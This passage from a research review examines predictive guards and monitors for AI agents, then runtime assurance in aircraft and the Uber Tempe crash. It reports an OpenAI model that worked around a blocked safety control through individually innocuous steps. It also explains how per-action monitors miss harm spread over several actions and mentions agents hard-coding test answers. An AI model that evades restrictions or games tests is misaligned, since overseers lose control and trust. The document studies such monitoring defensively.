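- 58 come from tasks whose surroundings the researchers had altered to add a hazard.

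In one altered task, the user asks the agent to clear YouTube pages from the browsing history. The researchers added two pages from other sites with "youtube" in their addresses. An agent that searches for the word and deletes every result will delete those two pages as well.

The last row of the table below shows how a guard would score if it approved every action.

| Guard | Correct on all 324 actions | Correct on the 58 from altered tasks |
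|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 79.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT 5.1 | 63.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 43.1% |
| DeAction, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 46.5% |
| Approving everything | 24.7% | 53.4% |

On the altered tasks, three of the four guards were right less often than a guard that approved everything would have been, and the fourth was barely better. With only 58 items, each score is uncertain by about 13 percentage points. The scores also count a guard as wrong when it labels an unsafe action as unrelated, even though it would still block the action. All four guards use models from 2025, so guards with newer models may do better.

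Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then had an agent carry out 45 altered tasks from start to finish. The agent could complete all the original versions. Without a guard, it finished 28 altered tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini, the best guard overall, 28 runs ended safely, 15 ended unsafely, and the guard stopped two. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that would have ended safely.

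The guard judges 80% of single actions correctly, but it prevented harm in only two of 17 unsafe runs. Its score on the altered tasks suggests that this is partly because much of the 80% comes from easier items. The guard also receives only the current screen, which may not show some hazards in the whole tasks, such as hidden files in a folder that the agent is about to rename.

### Harm spread over several actions

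Even accurate checks on individual actions can miss harm that results from a combination of them. Suppose an employee asks an agent to prepare a folder of accounts for an outside auditor. The agent copies the salary file into the folder to work out total staff costs. A check approves this because only the employee can open the folder. Later, the agent shares the folder with the auditor. A check that reads the command and the user's request approves this too, because the employee asked for it. The auditor can now read everyone's salary.

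To catch this, a monitor has to connect two commands issued an hour apart. The guards in *OSGuard* receive no earlier actions, so they would have to detect the salary file on the screen. Auto mode's classifier receives the earlier commands but has to find the relevant one in what may be a very long list.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal run, a safety control blocked an action, and the model achieved the same result through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is working around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert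 the user, who decides whether to continue.

This monitor assesses what outcome the actions are leading towards, so it is closer to a predictive monitor than to a check on a single command. But OpenAI does not describe it as estimating a probability or looking ahead a fixed number of steps.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that all the ones they missed were low-severity. These are the company's own judgments, and it does not give the number of cases, the miss rate or the false alarm rate. It also notes that the model did not always misbehave in the same way during a replay, which makes comparison with the original runs less exact.

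OpenAI restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. However, it had also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, so the monitor may not be the only reason. The label "low severity" is also open to question, because one of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out.

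## Can the later consequences of a software agent's action be foreseen, and does that make it safer?

Some actions cause damage long after they have run. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up Python, a programming language, for a project. The instructions don't mention a virtual environment, which would give the project its own copy of Python. To get the code running, the agent changes the version that the whole computer uses. A check on that command would probably approve it, because it solves the immediate problem. But the computer's package manager (the program that installs software) and other important services break because they depend on the old version. Repairing them may require reinstalling the operating system.

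Running the command in a sandbox first, as Caper does, would show which files it changes. But the breakdown appears only when someone next uses the package manager, so a guard would still have to predict it.

### A language model as a simulator

A world model predicts how the environment will change if the agent takes a given action. Engineers can write a car's world model as equations of motion, but no such equations exist for a click in an email program. Chen and colleagues instead use a language model, because it has learned from huge amounts of text how websites and programs usually respond. The guard gives the model a description of the screen and the proposed action, and the model writes a prediction of what will happen. For a click on "Format" in a word processor, it might write that a menu will open with an entry for paragraph settings.

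A written forecast leaves out most of what a picture of the next screen would contain. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, argue that this matters little for safety. A guard needs to know that a tap will open a payment page, but not what the page looks like. Their world model for phones therefore estimates

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the present screen, $a_t$ the proposed action and $s_{t+1}$ a description in words of what follows. They tested it with yes-or-no questions about the next screen, and it answered 76% correctly. GPT-5.1 answered 73% correctly and people 83%.

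Errors build up if the model bases each forecast on its previous one. If each step had a 76% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all five steps in a chain would be right only about a quarter of the time. SafePred therefore predicts the next screen and then the action's overall effect on the task, without writing out the steps in between.

A world model can also supply a guess at the tool responses that were missing from Alamdari and colleagues' sampled continuations.

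### From a forecast to a decision

Before the agent acts, SafePred's world model receives:

- a text description of the screen
- the proposed action
- the user's task
- a list of written safety policies
- up to seven earlier steps
- the agent's current plan.

A language model compiles the policies from safety documents and merges any that overlap. Chen and colleagues add a general policy that every action must help with the user's task.

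The world model then works through three stages in a single reply. First, it forecasts the action's short-term and long-term effects. In the short term, it predicts what will change on the screen. In the long term, it predicts whether the action will bring the task closer to completion, create an obstacle that nobody can undo, or lead away from what the user wanted. Next, it compares both forecasts with the policies and lists any policies the action would violate. Finally, if there are violations, it writes advice on how to do the task without them.

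A fixed rule turns the list of violations into a risk score. If $r(a)$ is the score of action $a$, the agent may choose only from

$$\{\, a : r(a) \le 0.7 \,\}.$$

In the tests, the agent proposed one action at a time. If an action scored above 0.7, the agent received the advice, revised its plan and proposed another action. This resembles ProbGuard's re-prompting, except that SafePred blocks the rejected action. In the Python example, a good long-term forecast would mention the services that depend on the old version, and the advice would be to create a virtual environment.

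In one recorded run, an agent had written a script that needed administrator rights and was about to test it. The world model predicted that a password prompt would appear and that the agent would type the word "password" into it. This would probably fail and could leave a password in a log. The action scored 0.8, and the advice was to stop at the prompt and let the user type the password. The agent followed this advice.

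The general policy covers wasted effort as well as danger. Another agent kept opening the same bookmark dialog without making progress, and its next click also scored 0.8. SafePred therefore helps prevent both, which probably helps explain why agents using it complete more tasks.

### The tests on OS-Harm and WASP

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on 100 desktop tasks from OS-Harm and 84 web tasks from WASP. The WASP tasks all contain instructions planted by an attacker. OS-Harm includes such attacks and tasks in which the agent may cause harm by its own mistakes. GPT-4o was the agent, and Qwen3-Max, a larger and newer model from Alibaba, was the world model. HarmonyGuard, an earlier reactive guard, compares the agent's output with written policies and returns corrections. It also used Qwen3-Max.

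| Guard | OS-Harm: policies followed | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: policies followed | WASP: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Chen and colleagues claim "over 97.6% safety performance", which refers to the policy columns. They also claim up to 21.4% better task performance than reactive guards. This is a difference of 21.4 percentage points, from 76.2% to 97.6% of WASP tasks completed.

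These are large improvements, but the WASP results provide little evidence about delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classify every WASP attack as a short-term risk. For example, an agent that obeys a planted instruction to email someone's password does the damage at once, and a reactive check could catch the email.

The test for delayed harm used 44 of the OS-Harm tasks, in which an agent might, for example, store a password in plain text or write a program that passes its tests only because the expected answers are built in. The agent violated a policy in three tasks without a guard and in none with SafePred. The general safety prompt also prevented all three violations, but the agent then completed only one task. With HarmonyGuard, the agent committed three violations and completed three tasks.

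Chen and colleagues report that SafePred completed 35% of these 44 tasks. That can't be right, because no whole number of tasks out of 44 comes to 35%. They give the same figure for all 100 tasks. Their other results imply that SafePred completed 11 of the 44, or 25%, while the agent without a guard completed 10. The direct evidence on delayed harm is three fewer violations and one more completed task, which could easily be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term forecast, the results were the same as with no guard. We would expect this if the forecast were useful, but the numbers are just as small.

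Another test suggests that SafePred isn't much better than reactive guards at recognising a dangerous step. On recorded WASP runs, it labelled 90.6% of steps correctly, against 89.5% for HarmonyGuard, and its false alarm rate was 4.5%, against 5.2%. Much of its advantage in live runs probably comes from the advice it gives after blocking an action. Without this advice, it still prevented every violation on the 44 tasks but completed only seven of them.

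SafePred used almost twice as many tokens per OS-Harm task as the agent alone. It also took about three times as long, which is roughly as long as HarmonyGuard took. Chen and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on forecasts by larger ones. With it, the agent followed the policies in 94% of OS-Harm tasks and completed 23%. The training forecasts also came from OS-Harm, so these results don't show how well the small model would do on unfamiliar tasks.

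Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests focus on immediate violations and contain few harms that are delayed or build up gradually.

### Later designs

Four guards published between June and August 2026 change different parts of this design.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to do both the forecasting and the judging. Half the reward for a forecast depends on how well it matches what happened later in a simulated run, and half on whether it leads to the correct verdict.

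*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the guard on the server that supplies the agent's tools. The guard predicts the state that a tool call will lead to and removes any tools that would be dangerous in that state, so an agent configuring a network might never be offered the command that disables the firewall. It also blocks the call if the predicted state is already unsafe.

SeerGuard, Yu and colleagues' system for phones, screens the user's request before the agent starts and then forecasts the result of every tap. If it predicts harm, it ends the task instead of requesting another action.

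*DreamGuard* replaces the written forecast with numbers. A small neural network keeps a summary of the run, predicts how the proposed action will change it, and computes separate scores for immediate danger and for danger that is building up.

Each guard did better overall than the alternatives in its developers' own tests, but some of the gains in safety came with a large loss of usefulness. Yu and colleagues combine safety and usefulness in a single score, but readers can calculate the separate rates from the published values. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, SeerGuard reduced the share of high-risk tasks that the agent carried out from about 37% to 13%, but it also reduced the share of low-risk tasks completed from about 92% to 65%. DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs, but in a separate test with live agents its safety rate was 72.9%.

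### Optional advice and a binding gate

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the steps between forecast and action separately, because comparing complete guards doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the forecasts.

They used two environments. HarnessAudit contains digital office tasks with limits on which tools and files the agent may use and what information it may pass on. IS-Bench contains simulated household tasks with hazards, such as pouring water next to a power strip. Four models acted as agents, and in the main tests each model also made its own forecasts, using SafePred's direct method. Every agent worked under three conditions:

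- **No forecast.** The agent acted as usual.
- **Advice.** The agent could request a forecast for a proposed action, then do whatever it chose.
- **Gate.** The guard checked proposed actions and blocked those it judged too risky. The agent then had to propose another, which the guard checked again.

The digital safety score starts at 100 and falls with each breach of the limits by an amount that depends on how serious the breach is. The completion score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. The last column shows the percentage of household runs that completed the task and passed the safety checks.

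| Agent | Condition | Digital safety | Digital completion | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | No forecast | 76.8 | 83.6 | 23.0% |
| | Advice | 73.4 | 84.4 | 24.2% |
| | Gate | 85.1 | 82.4 | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | No forecast | 69.5 | 88.1 | 20.4% |
| | Advice | 70.1 | 88.2 | 20.0% |
| | Gate | 72.2 | 88.2 | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | No forecast | 64.4 | 85.7 | 28.3% |
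| | Advice | 62.5 | 84.2 | 28.9% |
| | Gate | 74.5 | 77.3 | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | No forecast | 72.5 | 89.8 | 27.5% |
| | Advice | 75.1 | 83.3 | 22.0% |
| | Gate | 78.3 | 85.2 | 26.0% |

The gate raised digital safety for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, a more favourable result for forecasting than the study's title suggests. It also lowered completion scores for two agents, by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for GPT. In the household tasks, the gate clearly helped Gemini but lowered the safe completion rate for the other three.

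Advice had much less effect than the gate. It lowered Qwen's digital safety score from 76.81 to 73.40, whereas the gate raised it to 85.10. Some of the smaller differences in the table, such as the changes of 0.6 points for Gemini and 1.9 for GLM, may be chance. Zhao and colleagues ran Qwen without forecasts in three separate comparisons, and its safety score varied between 76.8 and 78.8. Qwen's drop with advice looks real, because it happened again when other models made the forecasts. Its score fell by 5.9 points with Gemini as the forecaster and by 4.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

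The household results are even less certain. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested advice when it was available, yet its safe completion rate was 5.5 points lower than when advice was unavailable. The drop must be due to chance or to the presence of an extra tool, because the model received no forecasts. Other household differences of this size are therefore weak evidence about the effect of forecasts.

On digital tasks, the gate raised average use from about 135,000 tokens per task to 850,000, or 6.3 times as many. Advice roughly doubled token use. On household tasks, the gate used about three times as many tokens as running without a forecast. Much of the increase comes from resending the run so far and the policies to the forecaster at each check, and from having the agent write new proposals after a block.

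### Forecasting several actions ahead

Zhao and colleagues then tested seven models as forecasters on recorded runs. Each model was given the run up to a certain point and the next proposed action, and had to predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The forecasts went as far as the sixth action in digital tasks and the third in household tasks.

Accuracy often looked stable as the horizon grew, while recall fell. This can happen when few actions are risky. Suppose 10 of 100 actions break a rule. A forecaster that catches eight of them and raises five false alarms is right in 93 cases. One that catches only two and raises no false alarms is right in 92, but recall has dropped from 80% to 20%. Zhao and colleagues also found that forecasts often became less reliable at identifying the right rule as the horizon grew.

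One exception was Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' working environments, which kept its recall fairly steady when it predicted the later action directly. Some forecasters improved at the later household steps. Forecasters also sometimes had higher recall when given the specific rules for the task than when given rules from other tasks or general safety advice.

Writing out every intermediate step did not reliably help. When Qwen3.5-27B wrote out the steps for the sixth digital action with the full rules, it was more accurate overall but caught fewer violations than when it predicted directly. This gives some support to SafePred's design, which skips the intermediate steps.

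Xiong and colleagues also found that forecasts depend heavily on evidence from late in a run. They limited their guard to the first part of each run and measured how often attacks succeeded, averaged over three sets of tests. With no guard, 43% of attacks succeeded. This fell to 28% when the guard received only the first quarter of the run, 17.5% with the first half and 7% with the whole run. More than half of the reduction therefore came from information that appeared after the first quarter.

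But predicting an agent's later actions is different from predicting the later consequences of its present action. Zhao and colleagues' labels refer to whether the sixth action itself breaks a rule, which depends on what the agent decides in the meantime and on tool results that don't exist yet. In the Python example, the harmful action is the one the agent is about to take, so a guard can foresee that the package manager will break without knowing anything about the agent's next five actions. Low recall at the sixth action is a serious problem for a guard that tries to predict what the agent will do later, but it is not evidence that a model can't foresee this kind of damage.

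### What agents do with a forecast

A correct forecast helps only if it changes what the agent does. When forecasts were optional, agents requested them in 25% to 47% of digital tasks and in at most 16% of household tasks. After receiving a forecast in a digital task, they changed their next action about nine times in ten. Most of these changes did not make an unsafe action safe, since the recorded rate of such corrections ranged from zero for GPT-5.6-Terra to 20% for Gemini.

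*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) also found that many agents rarely called a world model available to them as a tool, even when it would have improved their predictions. More capable models called it less. When agents did call it, they often simulated only one possible future instead of comparing several, and some overrode the simulation with overconfident reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' results fit the pattern of more capable models using such help less, since GPT-5.6-Terra had the highest digital completion score without forecasts and requested advice least often. They tested only four agents, though, so this may be a coincidence.

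Agents also took a forecast of no risk as a reason to stop checking. In one digital task, an agent drafted a compliance report and requested a forecast before filing it. The forecast put the risk at zero, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The benchmark recorded a violation of a rule about access to neighbouring cases. This could explain how advice lowers safety, because an agent that might have checked again instead relies on a mistaken forecast. A few recorded cases can't establish how often this happens.

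A guard can fail even when the agent tries to follow its advice. In a household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a power strip. The guard blocked the action and suggested switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still on. The agent poured the water, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

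Zhao and colleagues altered the gate's feedback to test whether the content of a forecast matters. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. In another, they inverted the whole forecast, so the guard treated risky actions as safe and safe ones as risky. In a third, they replaced the forecast with the results of running the action in a sandbox. The table gives the digital scores for Qwen3.5-27B.

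| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox results | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist without faithful use of the forecast. When they tested an irrelevant explanation, however, they changed the text that the agent received but kept the guard's original judgment of whether the action was risky, so the gate could still block actions on the basis of a real forecast. The result shows that Qwen didn't need to understand the reason for a block in order to be safer, but not that the forecast was unnecessary. Completion also fell by 10.5 points, which suggests that a relevant explanation helps the agent find a safe way to finish the task, as SafePred's advice is meant to do.

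Irrelevant explanations raised GLM's and Qwen's safety scores above their scores with normal feedback, but lowered Gemini's.

A guard's safety score means little unless its developers also report how much work the agent finished. With inverted forecasts, Gemini had a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7. Most actions in these tasks are harmless, so a guard that blocks harmless actions stops nearly all the work, and an agent that does almost nothing has few opportunities to break a rule.

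Sandbox results removed most of the uncertainty about an action's immediate effect, but Qwen and GLM were no safer with them than with normal forecasts. But Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 with normal forecasts to 82.4 with sandbox results, and its completion score rose slightly. Sandbox results can't prevent every violation, because the sandbox tests one action at a time and checks only certain rules.

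### How far does this answer SafePred?

Zhao and colleagues' results show that giving an agent more forecasts doesn't always make it safer. They are weaker evidence against SafePred's results, because the study used SafePred's forecasting method but didn't repeat its experiments.

Large differences between the agents may explain why SafePred increased the number of completed tasks and the gate in Zhao and colleagues' study did not. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o completed only 22% of the OS-Harm tasks without a guard, and its advice came from a stronger model. In Zhao and colleagues' main tests, newer agents made their own forecasts. Their digital completion scores were already between 84 and 90, so they had less to gain from advice about how to do the task. They could also foresee some dangers without a separate forecast. One agent, asked to clean an electric fan, switched it off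 first because it had reasoned that liquid and electricity were dangerous together. Using another model's forecasts did not make the gate more effective for Qwen. The gate raised Qwen's digital safety by only 2.7 points with Gemini's forecasts and 3.7 with DeepSeek's, compared with 8.3 with Qwen's own.

The two groups also measured different things. Chen and colleagues counted the runs that a language model judged to have followed the policies. The digital safety score in HarnessAudit adds up penalties of different sizes within each run. A rise from 87% to 99% on the first measure can't be compared with a rise from 76.8 to 85.1 on the second.

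The guards also differed in how they handled a blocked action. SafePred has the agent revise its plan, while Zhao and colleagues describe their gate as returning feedback and asking for a new action, with no separate step for revising the plan. On SafePred's 44 long-term tasks, removing plan revision brought back all three violations and reduced completed tasks from 11 to nine. These numbers are too small to prove that plan revision matters, but it could account for some of the difference between the studies.

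Both experiments found that a binding check can make agents safer on digital tasks but uses many more tokens. Neither shows how much of the improvement comes from looking ahead. Zhao and colleagues compared their gate with no gate, so a gate that judged only the present action might have done equally well. Chen and colleagues compared SafePred with reactive guards, but on tasks where most of the harm was immediate.

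Xiong and colleagues' experiments come closest to separating the two. With their complete guard, 7.2% of attacks succeeded, averaged over three sets of tests. When they removed only the forecast during operation, the rate rose to 12.3%. Part of this increase may have occurred because they had trained the guard to expect a forecast. But a version trained without any forecasting did worse still, at 14.9%, and its agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. When the guard received a summary of what really happened later in the run, the rate fell to 5.2%, so accurate forecasts did help it.

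Accuracy alone was not enough, however. When Xiong and colleagues rewarded forecasts only for matching what happened later, the rate doubled to 14.5%, and the agent completed about half as many harmless tasks. The forecasts were most useful when training also rewarded them for leading to correct verdicts. The general-purpose models in Zhao and colleagues' main tests forecast from a prompt, without this training, which may partly explain why their forecasts helped less.

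## How early must a warning come, and what should follow it?

A warning can be correct and still come too late. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and its monitor runs a check once a second. In the worst case, a danger becomes predictable just after one check, so a full second passes before the next. The monitor then needs 0.1 seconds to compute its result. If a program applies the brakes as soon as the alarm sounds, the decision takes almost no time, and braking at 6 m/s² stops the car in 2.5 seconds. The total is

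$$t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{compute}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} = 1.0 + 0.1 + 0 + 2.5 = 3.6 \text{ seconds}.$$

The horizon has to cover all four delays, but lead time has to cover only the last two because it starts at the alarm. The wait between checks is the easiest delay to shorten. Checking ten times a second would reduce the total to 2.7 seconds.

The 3.6 seconds include some margin if the obstacle is stationary, because a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. The car travels 16.5 metres before the brakes engage and 18.75 metres while braking, 35.25 metres in total. At a constant 15 metres per second, it would cover that distance in 2.35 seconds. If a monitor measures danger as the time to collision at the present speed, a warning at 2.35 seconds is therefore enough, with 1.25 of those seconds for braking.

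One of ProbGuard's collision warnings gave only 0.34 seconds' notice. At 15 m/s, a car covers 5.1 m in that time. Even if it immediately began braking at 6 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at 12.8 m/s. The same warning would give a car travelling at 4 m/s just enough time to stop, so a lead time in seconds means little without the speed.

UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for cars that keep their lane automatically, sets a limit of this kind for cut-ins. If a slower vehicle moves into the lane and holds its speed, the automated car must avoid hitting it whenever the time to collision at that moment exceeds

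$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference between the two speeds in metres per second. The first term is the time needed for braking at 6 m/s², and the second leaves a little time for the car to react. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If the automated car is doing 30 metres per second and the other vehicle 15, the limit is 1.25 + 0.35 = 1.6 seconds, or a gap of 24 metres. The monitor in the example can need 2.35 seconds at this closing speed, so a car that checks for danger only once a second could not reliably comply.

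### Waiting until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which can take control of a fighter aircraft, shows how a predictive monitor can wait and still act in time. Because a pilot flies the aircraft, the system's record is evidence about when to intervene, but not about how well anyone can predict a learned policy.

*Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) describes how the system continuously compares a predicted trajectory with a terrain profile from onboard elevation data. The instant the two touch, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity, until it is clear of the ground. The pilot can cancel the recovery at any time.

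A simplified calculation shows why a fixed minimum height would not work as well. Suppose an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second takes one second to roll upright and then pulls up at 5 g. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the pull, so the aircraft follows a curve with a radius of roughly $200^2/(4 \times 9.8) \approx 1{,}020$ metres. From a dive at angle $\gamma$, it loses about

$$200 \sin\gamma + 1{,}020\,(1 - \cos\gamma) \text{ metres}$$

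before it is level. That is about 240 metres from a 30-degree dive and 680 metres from a 60-degree dive. An alarm at 700 metres would be just in time for the steep dive, but it would interrupt the shallow one more than four seconds before it had to.

Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. Fabara quotes an Air Force engineer who explains that the system must not interfere with low-level flight or with strafing, in which the pilot dives towards a target to fire at it. Early in such a dive, an attacking pilot and an unconscious one may be on the same path until the attacking pilot pulls up. The system waits until it can only just recover the aircraft, which gives a conscious pilot as long as possible to pull up and so avoids most of the false alarms that an earlier intervention would cause.

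Waiting requires an accurate forecast. If the prediction could be wrong by 50 metres, the designers would have to add a 50-metre buffer above the terrain. In the 30-degree dive, this buffer would start the recovery half a second earlier and interrupt some attacks that would have ended safely. Fabara reports that engineers reduced these nuisance recoveries after flight tests in 2010, which included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. They adjusted the trajectory prediction, the recovery manoeuvre, the altitude buffers and how the system communicates with the pilot.

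*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a recovery over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at almost 9 g, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned him of his altitude and then told him to pull up, while his instructor called "recover" three times over the radio. Auto GCAS then took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average rate of the fall, the aircraft would have dropped 3,000 feet in a little over three seconds. In Thuloweit's interview with him, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the pilot remembers waking to his instructor's voice and pulling up, but the system had already begun the recovery. An alarm that depended on his response would probably have failed.

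Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch said it had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel's F-16s would also receive it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists one fewer of each, perhaps because it is older. The laboratory and Lockheed Martin both helped develop the system, so none of these counts is independent.

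In 2012, Fabara reported a forecast that Auto GCAS would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16, and it has already saved more than 10 pilots. But the developers' accounts give no rate of nuisance recoveries and do not list crashes that the system failed to prevent, so the laboratory's claim that it can prevent 98% of crashes of this type is hard to check. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

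### A trusted backup

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, a design in which a simple, trusted backup takes over from a controller that nobody has proved safe. Hobbs and colleagues call the untrusted part the primary controller. It can be a person, a neural network or any other program. At every moment it proposes a command $u_{\text{des}}$, and a monitor decides which command the machine carries out:

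$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{backup}} & \text{if waiting any longer could make the backup too late,} \\ u_{\text{des}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Much of the work lies in finding the point at which the backup would be too late. For a car that can brake at 6 m/s², with a wall $d$ metres ahead, the backup still works if

$$v^2 \le 2 \times 6 \times d.$$

At 15 metres per second, the car needs 18.75 metres to stop, so if it is 15 metres from the wall, a collision is already inevitable. The monitor has to hand over to the brakes before the car is within 18.75 metres of the wall, and it has to allow for the time until its next check. With the delays in the earlier example, the handover distance is 35.25 metres.

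Engineers can compute the boundary in advance, as in this formula, but for a complex machine the calculation may be impossible or may rule out many safe states. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup during operation. It runs the equations of motion forward as if the backup took over now, and checks that the machine avoids danger and ends in a state it can safely maintain. This method adapts more easily to new surroundings, but small errors in the sensors or the model can distort the simulation more as the manoeuvre gets longer. The Munich cars use the same idea for their fail-safe trajectories, checking each new plan separately.

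Because the safety argument concerns only the monitor and the backup, a company can retrain a learned policy every week without repeating the proof. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance is meant to add to confidence in the primary controller and can't replace that confidence.

Switching abruptly between two controllers can make the car jerk to and fro. If the backup brakes hard and returns control as soon as the car is safe, the primary controller may accelerate straight back to the boundary. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until the car meets a stated condition for release. Another is to change the primary controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the car safe, for instance by reducing acceleration early instead of braking at the last moment. This is more comfortable for passengers and causes less wear, but it requires more mathematics than a switch.

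Hobbs and colleagues suggest that runtime assurance could let engineers test new control programs on real machines. Aircraft flown by AI are an obvious use. *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, 2026) describes a test in which an AI system on board an experimental fighter, the X-62A, helped it evade a simulated missile. The test is evidence that AI is flying such aircraft, but the brief account doesn't mention a backup controller, so it isn't evidence that runtime assurance protects them.

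### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

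| Seconds before impact | What the system computed | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Drove on at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Alternately an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, either standing still or travelling along the next lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
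| 0.2 | Collision still unavoidable within its braking limits | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator took the steering wheel |

The first failure was in the prediction. Whenever the system reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. It also had no category for a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk. When the radar first detected her, the car was about 107 metres away and could have stopped in less than 30 metres within the system's limit on braking force. The system did not predict a collision until more than four seconds later.

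The second failure was in the response. Uber had programmed the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During the pause, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but she got no alert when the pause began. If the hazard remained afterward, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision altogether. If hard braking could not prevent the collision, the car would only slow down gradually.

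Removing the pause alone would not have prevented the crash. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s², but it could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to between 50 and 55. Uber later removed the pause, allowed the braking to build up four times as fast, and made the car brake hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. With the faster build-up, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 35 km/h.

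Auto GCAS and Uber's car were both designed to delay their response to avoid false alarms. Auto GCAS waits only while its recovery can still work, but Uber's car began its pause when it could no longer avoid the collision within its limits.

The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched it off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With its system on, the car would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 cases, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse. But the test shows that an independent backup can achieve a lot in little more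 than a second. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and left Volvo's system on.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause. By then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h, down from 72 at the time of the crash, so the change might still have caused problems at the earlier speed.

### Halting, replanning or calling a person

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone, looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before impact. The investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, since nothing blocked the view of the pedestrian during the last 5.6 seconds. But they also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of supervising a machine that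 rarely fails, and faulted Uber for not guarding against it.

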